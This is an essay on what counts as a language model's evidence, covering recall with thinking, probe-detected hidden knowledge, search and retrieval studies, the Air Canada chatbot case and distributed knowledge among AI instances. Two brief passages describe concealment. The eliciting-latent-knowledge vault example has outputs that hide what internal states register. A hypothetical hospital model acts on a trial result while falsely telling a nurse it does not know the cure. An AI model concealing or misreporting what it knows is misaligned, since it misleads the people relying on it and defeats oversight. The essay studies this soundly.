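Thinking helps models recall facts such as where a band first played, which is odd because there is nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and found that thinking produced correct answers that the models practically never reached without it. Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same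 length, its accuracy on one set of hard questions was 26.2 percent, compared with 20.6 percent without thinking.

Recalling related facts helped more. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without thinking, but got it right when it first listed the kings in order. A model can also invent the related facts, however. On the same hard questions, its final answers were right 41.4 percent of the time when all the related facts it gave were true and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On an easier set, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent. Question difficulty explains some of this difference, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

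Training also affects recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that models do not, by default, reason as well as they could about factual questions, and that further training can improve this reasoning. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), rewarding a model's rare correct answers can make them reliable without teaching it new facts. Training can also worsen recall. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), a model scored 43.95 percent on a general test of open questions after specialist training, down from 65.03, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly.

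### Answers that a model never gives

A model's internals might contain information that ordinary questions don't bring out. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center named the task of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". Its example was a model that predicts what a security camera will show in a vault containing a diamond. If a thief tampers with the camera, the model's internal states may reflect the theft while its predicted pictures still show the diamond. Collin Burns and colleagues later searched language models for an internal signal of truth without labeling which statements were true. They looked for a pattern that assigned probabilities to a statement and its negation that added up to 1. Critics replied that features unrelated to truth can meet that condition.

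Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined the idea in measurable terms. A scoring method uses the model to score a question's correct answers and some plausible wrong ones. If each correct answer is paired with each wrong one, the model's knowledge, relative to that method, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, such as the probability of generating an answer, or of writing "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. An internal score can also use hidden states, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers significantly better than every external score does.

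Their internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states from other questions to estimate whether an answer is correct. They tested three small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, though BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. Scoring answers by the model's probability of generating them ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, and asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight.

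Across the three models, the probe measured on average 40 percent more knowledge than the best external score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama. On 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

That last result is of limited use to anyone who wants to learn the answers. The researchers could identify these cases because they had an answer key and could add the correct answer to the list. When they used the probe to choose among only the answers the models had produced, accuracy rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, compared with 32 percent when the correct answer was always on the list. Someone without the key would therefore see many confident rankings, most of them wrong, and could not tell which were perfect.

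### Whether the facts are really hidden

Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to produce hidden facts may just depend on context, so that the right prompt would bring them out. *Inside-Out* does not rule this out, because it used one wording for each question, and a thousand answers sampled from an unhelpful prompt may be no better than one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a direct way to test the suggestion. The test gives the model only the first token of the correct answer, lets it produce the rest, and compares the result with what happens after equally likely wrong first tokens.

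Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output probabilities. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered "yes" every time, though half the conclusions did not follow. But it gave "yes" a higher probability for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one in about 89 percent of comparisons. An internal probe told them apart about 96 percent of the time. Raising the probability required to count an answer as "yes" increased accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage almost disappeared.

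This shows that a model's credence can be far from the information it contains. Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring a model's credence in a claim by asking it whether the claim is true, then dividing the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent. By that measure, the small model's credence was above 0.5 for every conclusion, including the invalid ones. The facts in *Inside-Out* may not be as easy to recover. That study already compared the probe with the model's own probability of "True", and its measure depends only on the ranking, so moving a cut-off could not close the gap. Villuri and colleagues also used logic and maze problems, which provide only weak evidence about memory for facts.

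A probe may also detect only how hard a question is, rather than what the model remembers. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on a different model's hidden states usually did about as well as probes on its own. The model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5 percent only on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, and they gave none in mathematics. So a model's internals contain some information about its memory that can't be found elsewhere, but only a modest amount. The evidence that recall depends on context is much stronger than the evidence that models store facts no prompt could bring out.

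### Four ways to have a fact

Suppose a hospital's model is advising Jill and the trial showing that C is the cure was in its training text. The model might state the result as soon as the question arises, or only after thinking. It might state it only under a lucky prompt, such as the opening of the original article. Or the result might be legible only to outsiders who examine the model's internals. The three views of evidence give these verdicts:

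| How the model has the fact | Evidence is what it knows or has in mind | Evidence includes what it is in a position to know | Evidence includes what it should have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| States it at once | Yes if stored knowledge counts; otherwise only when it is in the context window | Yes | Yes |
| States it after thinking | Not yet, but the model may have reason to think first | Yes, if it has time and tokens to think | Yes, if others may expect it to think |
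| States it only under a lucky prompt | No | No | At most as a reason not to rely on a contrary belief |
| Legible only to outsiders | No | No | At most as a reason not to rely on a contrary belief |

The strict version of the narrow view gives the wrong result for facts that the model would state at once. The text in the context window is the nearest counterpart to what a person has in mind. If only that text counted as evidence, a model working out a dose would have no evidence of a well-known drug interaction until it wrote the interaction down. Richard Feldman's account gives the same kind of wrong result in the case of the doctor and her patient's allergy.

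Thinking is harder to classify, because writing 2,000 tokens before answering may look like further inquiry. A fact that thinking would reliably bring out should count if the model has enough tokens, since thinking fetches nothing from outside and is more like pausing to remember a name than opening a handbook. Reliability matters because, with the values used for Jill's drugs, C is a better choice than A only if it is more than about 98 percent likely to be the cure. If the model's recollections of drug trials were right only 71 percent of the time, like the better answers on the easier questions in *Thinking to Recall*, it should recommend A and suggest that Jill check the handbook.

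Failing to recall something is also evidence. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that drug A interacts fatally with another medicine John takes. Suppose also that the model never recalls an interaction that doesn't exist, and that it would recall a real one as often as Gemini 3 Pro recalled obscure facts, which is about 60 percent of the time without thinking and 79 percent with it. If the model recalls no interaction, the risk falls to about 0.4 percent without thinking and 0.2 percent with it. The model therefore has evidence, though not proof, that A is safe, and the evidence is stronger if it has thought first.

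Recalling only part of the evidence can do more damage than recalling none. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested newer models, including Kimi-K3, on 1,094 questions about obscure facts with more than one documented answer. The three strongest models failed to recall any verified answer in only 2.19 to 2.65 percent of cases, but they often left out some of the answers. A model that recalls the trial favouring C but not its later retraction is left with strongly misleading evidence, like Williamson's agent who learned two facts about a number and forgot one.

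### Lucky prompts and lists of options

A model can write any text, so it could prompt itself to state the trial result by writing the opening of the article. But it doesn't know which text to write, so in Schwarz's terms it can retrieve the fact effectively but not transparently. The fact should not count as its evidence, for the same reason that Jill's forgotten report should not count as hers.

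However, the choice itself may supply the prompt. Jill is asking a multiple-choice question, which of B and C would cure John, and models often recognise answers that they cannot recall. The same stored trial can therefore be evidence for a model choosing between two named drugs but not for one searching through 24,000. A model's evidence can then differ between decisions even when its stored information is the same. This fits what evidence is for, since the model can use the trial only when choosing between the two drugs.

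Prompts can also supply information. If Jill asks, "Wasn't it C that cured everyone?", and the model agrees, the answer may come from her question rather than from the weights. A sensible test is whether the model would have agreed as readily if she had named B. *On the Tip of the Tongue* applies this kind of test by comparing correct first tokens with equally likely wrong ones.

A model might be able to recall the trial until its developer gives it specialist training. The compromise suggested for the accessibility view ignores habits of neglect that a model learned in training. Applied to memory, it would make the lost trial part of the model's evidence, because the same network would recall it without the extra training. That goes too far, because a model that can no longer recall the trial has nothing to attend to, unlike a model that skips badly written complaints in its context window.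 The compromise should cover only text in the context window, and the developer should be responsible for the lost recall.

### Tacit knowledge

Some philosophers describe what is in the weights as tacit knowledge, which people have when they follow the grammar of their language without being able to state its rules. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends this description with three conditions from the philosopher Martin Davies:

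- The system's inputs and outputs must represent something.
- A common internal mechanism must produce all the outputs that express the same fact. Questions about where to find the Eiffel Tower should all lead to "Paris" by the same route.
- Inputs with similar meanings must share a property that sets this mechanism going.

Davies thought neural networks failed the last condition, since a network represents "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similar representations are enough, and cites an experiment in which researchers edited a few of a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The model's answers to reworded questions usually changed too, but its answers about other things mostly did not. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. It comes from GPT-J, an early model, and later work found that edits elsewhere in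 the model worked about as well, so nobody can be sure the researchers had found the mechanism.

The description fits a fact that a model can state in many wordings, but it doesn't fit every encoded fact. A model can pass the encoding test by completing one memorised passage, and Davies's condition about a common mechanism excludes outputs memorised one by one. The reversal results also suggest that a model may need two pieces of tacit knowledge for what we would call one fact.

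Even genuine tacit knowledge is not automatically evidence. Suppose the forgotten trial makes the model slightly more inclined to write "C", but the model cannot state the result or explain the inclination. The model is then like Jill when she has a vague feeling that C is the cure, and she should still give A. If the model had a record showing that such inclinations were nearly always right, that record would be evidence.

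### Whether models know anything

If evidence is knowledge, a model that knows nothing has no evidence, not even the text in its context window. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists, whether language models know things. Among the philosophers, 54 percent said no and 11 percent said yes, while 31 percent of the computer scientists said no and 34 percent said yes. When asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24 percent of the philosophers and 55 percent of the computer scientists said yes.

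The answer depends partly on what people mean by knowledge. Fierro and colleagues found that Llama 3, a small model, said that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. The model did not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge must be consistent with everything else one believes, but perhaps it did if a true belief with a good justification is enough, since it could explain correctly why they count as mammals. The philosophers they surveyed were most favourable to a definition on which knowledge comes from intellectual virtue, meaning roughly that the believer reached the truth because it was aiming at it. They strongly rejected the definition based on Williamson's view, but the survey had turned that view into the claim that a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", so we can infer little from their rejection about whether evidence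 is the same thing as knowledge.

The survey predates all the models that Calderon and colleagues found strongest, so opinions may have changed. But a hospital cannot wait for philosophers to agree before deciding what its model should recommend. It can instead ask whether the model can reliably use a fact for the decision at hand. This test gives the results that equating evidence with knowledge was meant to give, without assuming that the model literally knows anything.

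### Evidence for the developer

A fact that only outsiders can read from a model's internals is at most evidence for the outsiders, not for the model. If a developer runs a probe on the hospital's model and the probe ranks C above B, the developer gains evidence that the model lacks. Until the developer runs the probe, the ranking is no more evidence than an entry in an unopened handbook.

The developer also learns less than the trial result, only that the probe favours C, and the value of this information depends on how often the probe's rankings are right. If the probe picked the right drug 90 percent of the time, the expected value of giving C would be 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1000 = −10, and Jill should still give A. The developer could have the system write the probe's score and error rate into the context window, which would give the model the same evidence as the developer.

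The diamond example needs a different verdict, because there the model may use information that it does not report. Suppose the hospital's model ordered extra stock of C because of the trial, but told Jill that it did not know which drug was the cure. The trial result would be part of the model's evidence, because the model had used it to make a choice, and its answer to Jill would be false. Most of the experiments above could not distinguish such a model from one that had failed to recall the trial, because they compared answers and probes without giving the models anything to decide. To find out what evidence a model has, researchers would also need to observe what it does when the stored fact would change its best choice.

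## Whether what an AI could look up counts as its evidence

Suppose the hospital's model recalls nothing useful about drugs B and C, but a report of the trial that identifies C as the cure exists outside its weights. The report could be in any of four places:

- In the context window, because Jill pasted it in with her question.
- In a file that Jill attached, which the model can open but has not opened.
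- On a web page that one obvious search would find.
- In an archive where finding it would take hours.

If the report is in the context window, the model is in a position to know its contents, because it only has to process text it already has. In the other three cases it must first run a tool, so it is only in a position to come to know them. Simion draws this line strictly and so excludes both the attached file and the archive from the model's evidence. That seems harsh for the file, which a tool could open in a fraction of a second.

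### When a lookup is almost instant

Speed alone can't decide what an agent is in a position to know, because acting on the world can be faster than thinking. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, cite measurements of people playing Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000.

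A better reason for the line is that the file's content can't affect the model's recommendation until the model opens the file. If the model had to answer now, it would have to recommend A whatever the file contained. It has to use the evidence it already has, such as the file's name, to decide whether to open the file, just as Watson had to decide whether to look at Moriarty's note.

A faster lookup does lose fewer points. Learning which drug is the cure is worth up to 20 points to Jill. If opening the file loses 0.01 points, the model should open it even if the chance that the file will identify the cure is only one in a thousand, since 0.001 × 20 = 0.02. Spending hours in the archive might lose more than 20 points, in which case the model should recommend A instead.

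So it makes little practical difference whether the attached file counts as evidence. If it does, the model ought to recommend C. If it doesn't, the model ought to open the file and then recommend C. On both views, a model that recommends A without opening the file has made a mistake.

The difference is larger when the model has no reason to open a particular file. Suppose the archive holds ten million files and the model can open any one of them in a tenth of a second. Opening them all would take more than 11 days. If every file the model could open quickly counted as evidence, the whole archive would count, and Fassio's problem about facts that an agent can reach only separately would arise again for ten million files.

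### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers offer a reason to count some outside information as the agent's own before the agent looks it up. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too.

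Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions the way Inga's memory guides hers. Saying that he believed only that the notebook contained the address would add a step to the explanation that we don't add for Inga.

If they are right, equating evidence with knowledge is less restrictive than it looks. Otto's entry is true and he has good grounds to trust it, so he may know the address, and have it as evidence, before he takes the notebook out of his pocket.

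Clark and Chalmers list four features that make the notebook so much like memory:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- The information in it is directly available without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. They think the internet will probably fail several of these conditions unless the user is unusually reliant, skilled and trusting, but that some files on a person's own computer may meet them.

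The web page about C doesn't qualify, for similar reasons. The model has never seen it, somebody could change it overnight, and a careful model would not accept it automatically. Notes that the model wrote while working on John's case last week come much closer to qualifying, provided it consults them whenever his treatment comes up. Jill's attached file is easy to open, but the model has never endorsed its contents.

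Belief and evidence differ in two ways that limit what the notebook example can show. The first concerns trust. A gullible model that accepted every search result would meet the third condition better than a careful one, but gullibility shouldn't give a model more evidence. For evidence, the condition should require the agent to have good reason to trust the store.

The other concerns timing. Clark and Chalmers argue that an occasional disconnection, such as when Otto showers without his notebook, does not end his belief, just as sleep does not end Inga's. That is plausible for belief, but evidence for a decision has to be usable when the agent decides, and Otto could not use the entry if he had to choose a street while he was in the shower.

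### A language model with an outside memory

Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) is about people who think with the help of AI, and describes it as part of human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether an AI model can have an extended memory of its own. They built a system called Digital Andy by connecting a version of GPT-3.5 to a database of 58 of Clark's publications. When a user asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the model's context window.

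They conclude that Digital Andy is not like Otto, because the app starts the search and the model only receives the results. This is the lead author's view, and the three disagree about how much the difference matters. It matters a good deal for evidence, because a model that cannot start a search is not in a position to come to know what is in the database. Once the app has inserted a passage, the model is in a position to know what that passage says. Models that choose when to search are closer to Otto, and we can fault them for failing to look.

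Digital Andy also shows that "one search away" is a vague description. The app could search Clark's work by paragraph (156 tokens on average) or by section (1,146 tokens on average). When asked about Clark's cat, Lolo, the app found the relevant passage by searching paragraphs. The section search covered the same text, but the longer sections obscured the detail, so it retrieved nothing about Lolo and gave no sign that Clark had a cat. Otto knows how to find an address in his notebook, but a model usually has no information about how the text it searches is indexed.

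### Facts that fit in the window one at a time

Naoko had time to read either of two test results but not both. Language models can face the same problem because their context windows are limited. Smart and colleagues designed their database to work with a version of GPT-3.5 whose context window held 4,096 tokens, including the answer, and allowed sections of up to 3,000 tokens. If the right cure depended on two sections of 2,500 tokens each, that model, like Naoko, could read either but not both.

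Smart and colleagues ran their tests on a newer version of the model with a larger window, but the app still supplied only five of the 1,086 sections for each question. A model can get around such limits by taking notes on one section before it reads another, but it doesn't yet know what the other section says, so its notes may leave out a detail that turns out to matter.

Current models have much larger windows, but a model that can hold two facts may still be unable to use them together. Researchers can test this by placing two facts far apart in a long document, asking about each separately, and then asking a question that requires both. Suppose a model uses each fact correctly 98 percent of the time. If its failures were independent, it would have both facts available about 96 percent of the time. If it answered only 70 percent of the joint questions correctly, but nearly all of them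 when the same facts were side by side in a short text, then it could use each fact in the long document separately but often not both together. Without such figures for the hospital's model, we should not assume that a 500-page medical record in its context window is, as a whole, part of its evidence.

### Whether models search when they need to

Otto's notebook counts as memory partly because he consults it whenever it is relevant. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested whether commercial models do the same with their vendors' search tools. They wrote 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believe came after the models' training, and 200 about widely known facts. Every question was multiple choice, with "not enough information" as an option.

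GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90 percent of the news questions and 1 percent of the others. Mistral Small gave usable results for 191 news questions. It searched on 39 of them and answered 38 of those correctly. On 90 of the remaining 152, it replied that it didn't have enough information, which a search might well have supplied. The comparison is not quite fair to Mistral Small, which was instructed to search only for current or obscure information. GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of how the researchers' code sent its prompts.

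Even the two best models depended partly on the wording of the question. About 58 percent of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the 200 other questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model by the share of news questions on which it searched and answered correctly, minus the share on which it neither searched nor gave a correct, well-reasoned answer. The two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions with a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without.

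A strong model may not need to search for something that a weaker one must look up. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore counted a model as needing a tool for a question if it failed at least once in ten attempts without the tool. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 817 factual questions. Their counts imply that the models searched on 26 to 43 percent of the questions where they needed a search and on 17 to 34 percent of those where they didn't.

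This definition of need is strict. A model with a 95 percent chance of being right on each attempt would still get at least one of ten attempts wrong about 40 percent of the time. The strictness suits Jill's case, though, because a wrong answer could kill John.

Cheng and colleagues trained probes to predict from the models' hidden states whether a model needed a tool. The need was often detectable there, and most mismatches arose between this signal and the model's action. The signal was weaker for factual questions than for arithmetic. *Search2Skill* (2026) found a related pattern in four Qwen3 models, which chose to search 27 to 36 percentage points more often on science questions they got wrong than on those they got right. So models have some information about their own gaps but use it unreliably.

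Searching can also make a model's answers worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined fell from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of that fall; the average for the other eight fell from about 53 to 50 percent. In a separate test of o4-mini, accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while the model declined fewer and fewer unanswerable questions. A search lasting hours may therefore lead a model to answer more questions that it should decline.

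### When retrieved text conflicts with memory

Models sometimes rely too heavily on search results. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a system whose model had learned the correct value of an identifier in training. A search returned a wrong value, and the system used it to calculate its answer. In other cases, the model abandoned a correct answer after a search found nothing.

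Models also make the opposite mistake. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) examined 66 questions that a small search model got wrong and its larger teacher got right. In 33 of them, the small model had relied on its own false beliefs or distrusted the text it retrieved. Examples of these two mistakes don't show how often models resolve conflicts correctly.

Xie and colleagues measured a related effect by grouping unanswerable questions according to what the search returned. When all the relevant documents seemed to support an answer, six models correctly declined to answer only 16 to 20 percent of the time. When all of them indicated that there was no answer, the models declined 89 to 99 percent of the time. The questions in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up only 13 to 22 percent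 of what the searches returned, because people write much more about what they know than about what nobody knows.

The hospital's model ought to weigh both sources. Suppose its memory makes C 90 percent likely to be the cure, and it then finds a page that names the right drug 95 percent of the time, with errors independent of its own. If the page names B, the probability that C is the cure falls to

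(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32,

and the model ought to recommend A. If the page names C, the probability rises to 0.994, the expected value of C is about 94, and the model ought to recommend C. Without the page it ought to recommend A.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a customer who received wrong information from a chatbot along with a link to the correct rule. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and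 the airline refused to refund the difference.

The tribunal expected Air Canada to take reasonable care that everything on its website was accurate, including its chatbot's answers. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

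(The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually imply damages of $670.88, because the tribunal made two $10 errors in its sums. Like Jill's notes, the figures entailed an answer that their reader did not reach.)

The ruling carries limited weight. In a post to a mailing list on the law of obligations, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) calls the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The law firm Lerners reports that Moffatt did not read the linked page, but the decision does not state whether he did. Like the rules on constructive knowledge, the ruling determines who bears a loss but does not determine what evidence Moffatt had.

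Its reasoning nevertheless fits the view that the unread page was not part of Moffatt's evidence. Nothing suggested that the chatbot was wrong, so Moffatt had little reason to check. If a customer thought there was one chance in a thousand of an error costing $650, checking would be worth at most 65 cents, too little to justify the effort on the day a relative died. An AI agent booking the flights could open the page almost instantly for far less than 65 cents, so it ought to check at the same odds. The airline controlled both texts, and comparing them once would have protected every later customer. The effort and benefit of checking differ in each case, which explains the different standards without assuming that anyone already had the page as evidence.

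### What would favour counting reachable information

The case for counting a store as evidence would be much stronger if a model chose equally well whether a fact was in the store or already in its context window. To test this, researchers could give a model decisions like Jill's, in which one fact changes the best option. In half of them the fact would be in the window, and in the other half it would be in a file among many irrelevant ones, with nothing in the question to suggest it was there. The researchers should also make some stored entries false, with signs of the error, to test whether the model relies on the store only when it should.

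If the model did as well with the stored facts as with those in the window, the store would be guiding it much as memory guides Inga. That would be a good reason to count the stored facts as its evidence, as long as it had time to look them up before it had to act. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested fell far short of this standard, failing to search on more than half of the questions where they needed to. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast came closer, but less so when the question contained no cue. A good result would also apply only to the store tested, because a model that reliably consults its own notes may still search the web badly.

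## Whose evidence counts when many AI instances work for one organisation

In the fourth version of Jill's case, a colleague down the corridor knows which drug is the cure. The boundary between colleagues is less clear when they are copies of one AI model. A hospital might run thousands of instances of a model, each a separate run with the same weights but its own context window. One instance reads trial reports, another checks the pharmacy's stock, and a third advises Jill. When the third recommends a drug, does the hospital's evidence include what the other two have read?

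The instances' shared weights don't determine whose evidence counts. Every instance has the same stored information, so they differ only in what their context windows contain and what their tools can access.

### Distributed knowledge

Logicians call what the members of a group know between them distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a claim if the claim is true in every situation that no member can rule out. In an example from Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, one member knows *p* and another knows that *p* implies *q*, so the group has distributed knowledge of *q*.

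Suppose the trial reports identify drugs only by code numbers. The trial reader knows that compound 7 cured every patient (*p*). The stock checker knows that compound 7 is drug C, so it knows that if *p* is true, then C is the cure (*q*).

| Situation | Can the trial reader rule it out? | Can the stock checker rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| *p* true, *q* true | No | No |
| *p* true, *q* false | No | Yes |
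| *p* false, *q* true | Yes | No |
| *p* false, *q* false | Yes | No |

Combining their information leaves only the first situation. Since *q* is true there, the two instances have distributed knowledge that C is the cure. Neither knows it alone, because the trial reader can't rule out the second situation and the stock checker can't rule out the fourth.

A single message in either direction would let the recipient work out *q*. According to *Learning What Others Know* (2021), if the instances shared all their information, their distributed knowledge would become common knowledge. For *q* to be common knowledge, every instance must know *q*, know that every instance knows it, and so on without end. If the hospital privately told each instance that C is the cure, both would know it, but neither could count on the other to warn doctors against B.

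Galimullin (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, describes distributed knowledge as what the members of a group could learn if they combined what they know. This is only roughly right, and *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016) warns that informal descriptions are often inaccurate. For example, the two instances have distributed knowledge that C is the cure and that the trial reader doesn't know it. But the trial reader could never learn both parts, because learning that C is the cure would make the second part false. The standard definition also assumes logical omniscience. If two instances each held half of Jill's notes, they would have distributed knowledge of the cure even though they would still need a week of calculation to work it out.

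### What belongs to the group

A group can have less evidence than its members have between them, so the simplest account, on which a group's evidence is the sum of its members' evidence, includes too much. A nurse who has privately decided to move abroad knows that she will resign, but the hospital has no evidence of it until she tells someone. The sum account also brings back obligations that can be met only by guessing. If the trial reader and the stock checker never communicate, then on the sum account the hospital still ought to give C, although no person or system involved in prescribing can identify C as the cure.

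But a group that ignores its members' combined evidence can be badly wrong. Suppose two instances each learn a different one of the two facts in Williamson's number example. Each should be almost certain that the number is odd, so both would vote for odd, but the two facts together show that it is 50.

Jennifer Lackey's account of group belief protects against this. She imagines 100 museum guards who each justifiably believe that a man stole a painting. Their reasons are compatible, but for each reason, another guard has information that undermines it. Lackey judges that the group is not justified in believing that the thief was a man. On her account, a group is justified in believing a claim only if enough of the members who matter to its decisions justifiably believe it for compatible reasons, and full disclosure and discussion of the evidence would not undermine it. Pooled evidence can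 therefore remove a group's justification, but it can't justify a belief that no member holds. In the 3:AM interview *On Testimony*, Lackey says that the question of when evidence is available to a group as a whole needs its own answer.

The number of members who have a fact can't determine whether it counts as evidence. A narrower account that counts only the evidence most members share would exclude a specialist's test result, even when the specialist makes the decision.

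Other philosophers treat a group's knowledge or judgement as a state of the group itself. Christian List and Philip Pettit show that a group's judgement can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose three instances review a trial for a hospital, and the trial is reliable only if the researchers assigned patients at random and kept complete records. The first instance accepts both conditions, the second accepts only random assignment, and the third accepts only complete records. Each condition has majority support, but only the first instance accepts the trial. If the hospital takes a majority vote on each condition and draws its conclusion from the results, it will accept a trial that most of its reviewers think unreliable.

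Alexander Bird argues that science can know a result that no living person knows, if it was published in a journal where researchers who need it can find it. *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* defends a similar view against Lackey's objections. On that view, a group can know something that no member knows if its "epistemic structure" works properly for the group's purposes. This structure can include devices that store or process information.

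This suits an organisation where databases and programs pass on most of the information, but it needs a time limit. A journal article is available to a researcher with a month to search but not to a doctor with a minute. A sensible test is whether the organisation's working procedures would bring the fact to whoever or whatever is deciding before the decision is due. By this test, a trial report may be evidence for next week's purchasing meeting but not for tonight's prescription.

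### Lead models and subagents

In Anthropic's Research feature, which the company described in June 2025, a lead model divides a question among several subagents. Each subagent searches in its own context window and sends back a condensed report, which the lead model uses to write its answer or plan more searches.

Condensing the reports saves space, but it can remove the deciding fact. The stock checker has no reason to report that compound 7 is drug C unless it knows that another instance has found a result for compound 7. The lead model can more easily notice the gap, because it assigned each subagent's task and can ask follow-up questions.

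Whether to ask the other instances depends on how many points asking would lose. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some instance in the hospital has a fact that would identify the cure. Learning which drug is the cure is worth up to 20 points to Jill, so asking is worth up to 2. If the hospital runs 1,000 instances and each question loses 0.01 points, asking them all would lose 10 points. Searching shared notes would be well worth it if it lost only 0.05 points. The hospital can therefore change what its instances ought to do by giving them shared notes.

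A lead model also has to be careful about relying on agreement between copies. Calculating twice helped Jill because the two calculations had independent errors. If two instances of one model did the calculations and always made the same mistakes, their answers would never disagree, and the expected value would fall from 85.35 to 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1000 − 10 = 35. Real instances' errors are probably partly correlated, since the instances share weights but can reach an answer in different ways.

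### Hidden profiles

Psychologists have long studied groups whose members hold different facts. In a hidden profile, the facts everyone has favour a wrong option, and only the facts members hold separately reveal the right one. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis of such studies, which found that groups talked much more about facts everyone had than about facts only one member had. They were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members each had all the facts.

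Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave groups of AI agents 65 problems of this kind in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one problem, four agents choose between three destinations. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill looks worst, because its school lacks privacy and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. But one agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water, which together rule out West City. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a massive fire is blocking the truck, which counts against East Town. North Hill, which still has a driveway, is the right choice.

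Across 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for a single agent that had all the facts from the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1 percent after discussion and about 98 percent with all the facts. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. People had the same difficulty, but to a lesser degree. On three of the problems, they chose correctly 38.5 percent of the time after discussion and 60.4 percent with all the facts, compared with 23.3 and 73.3 percent for GPT-4.1.

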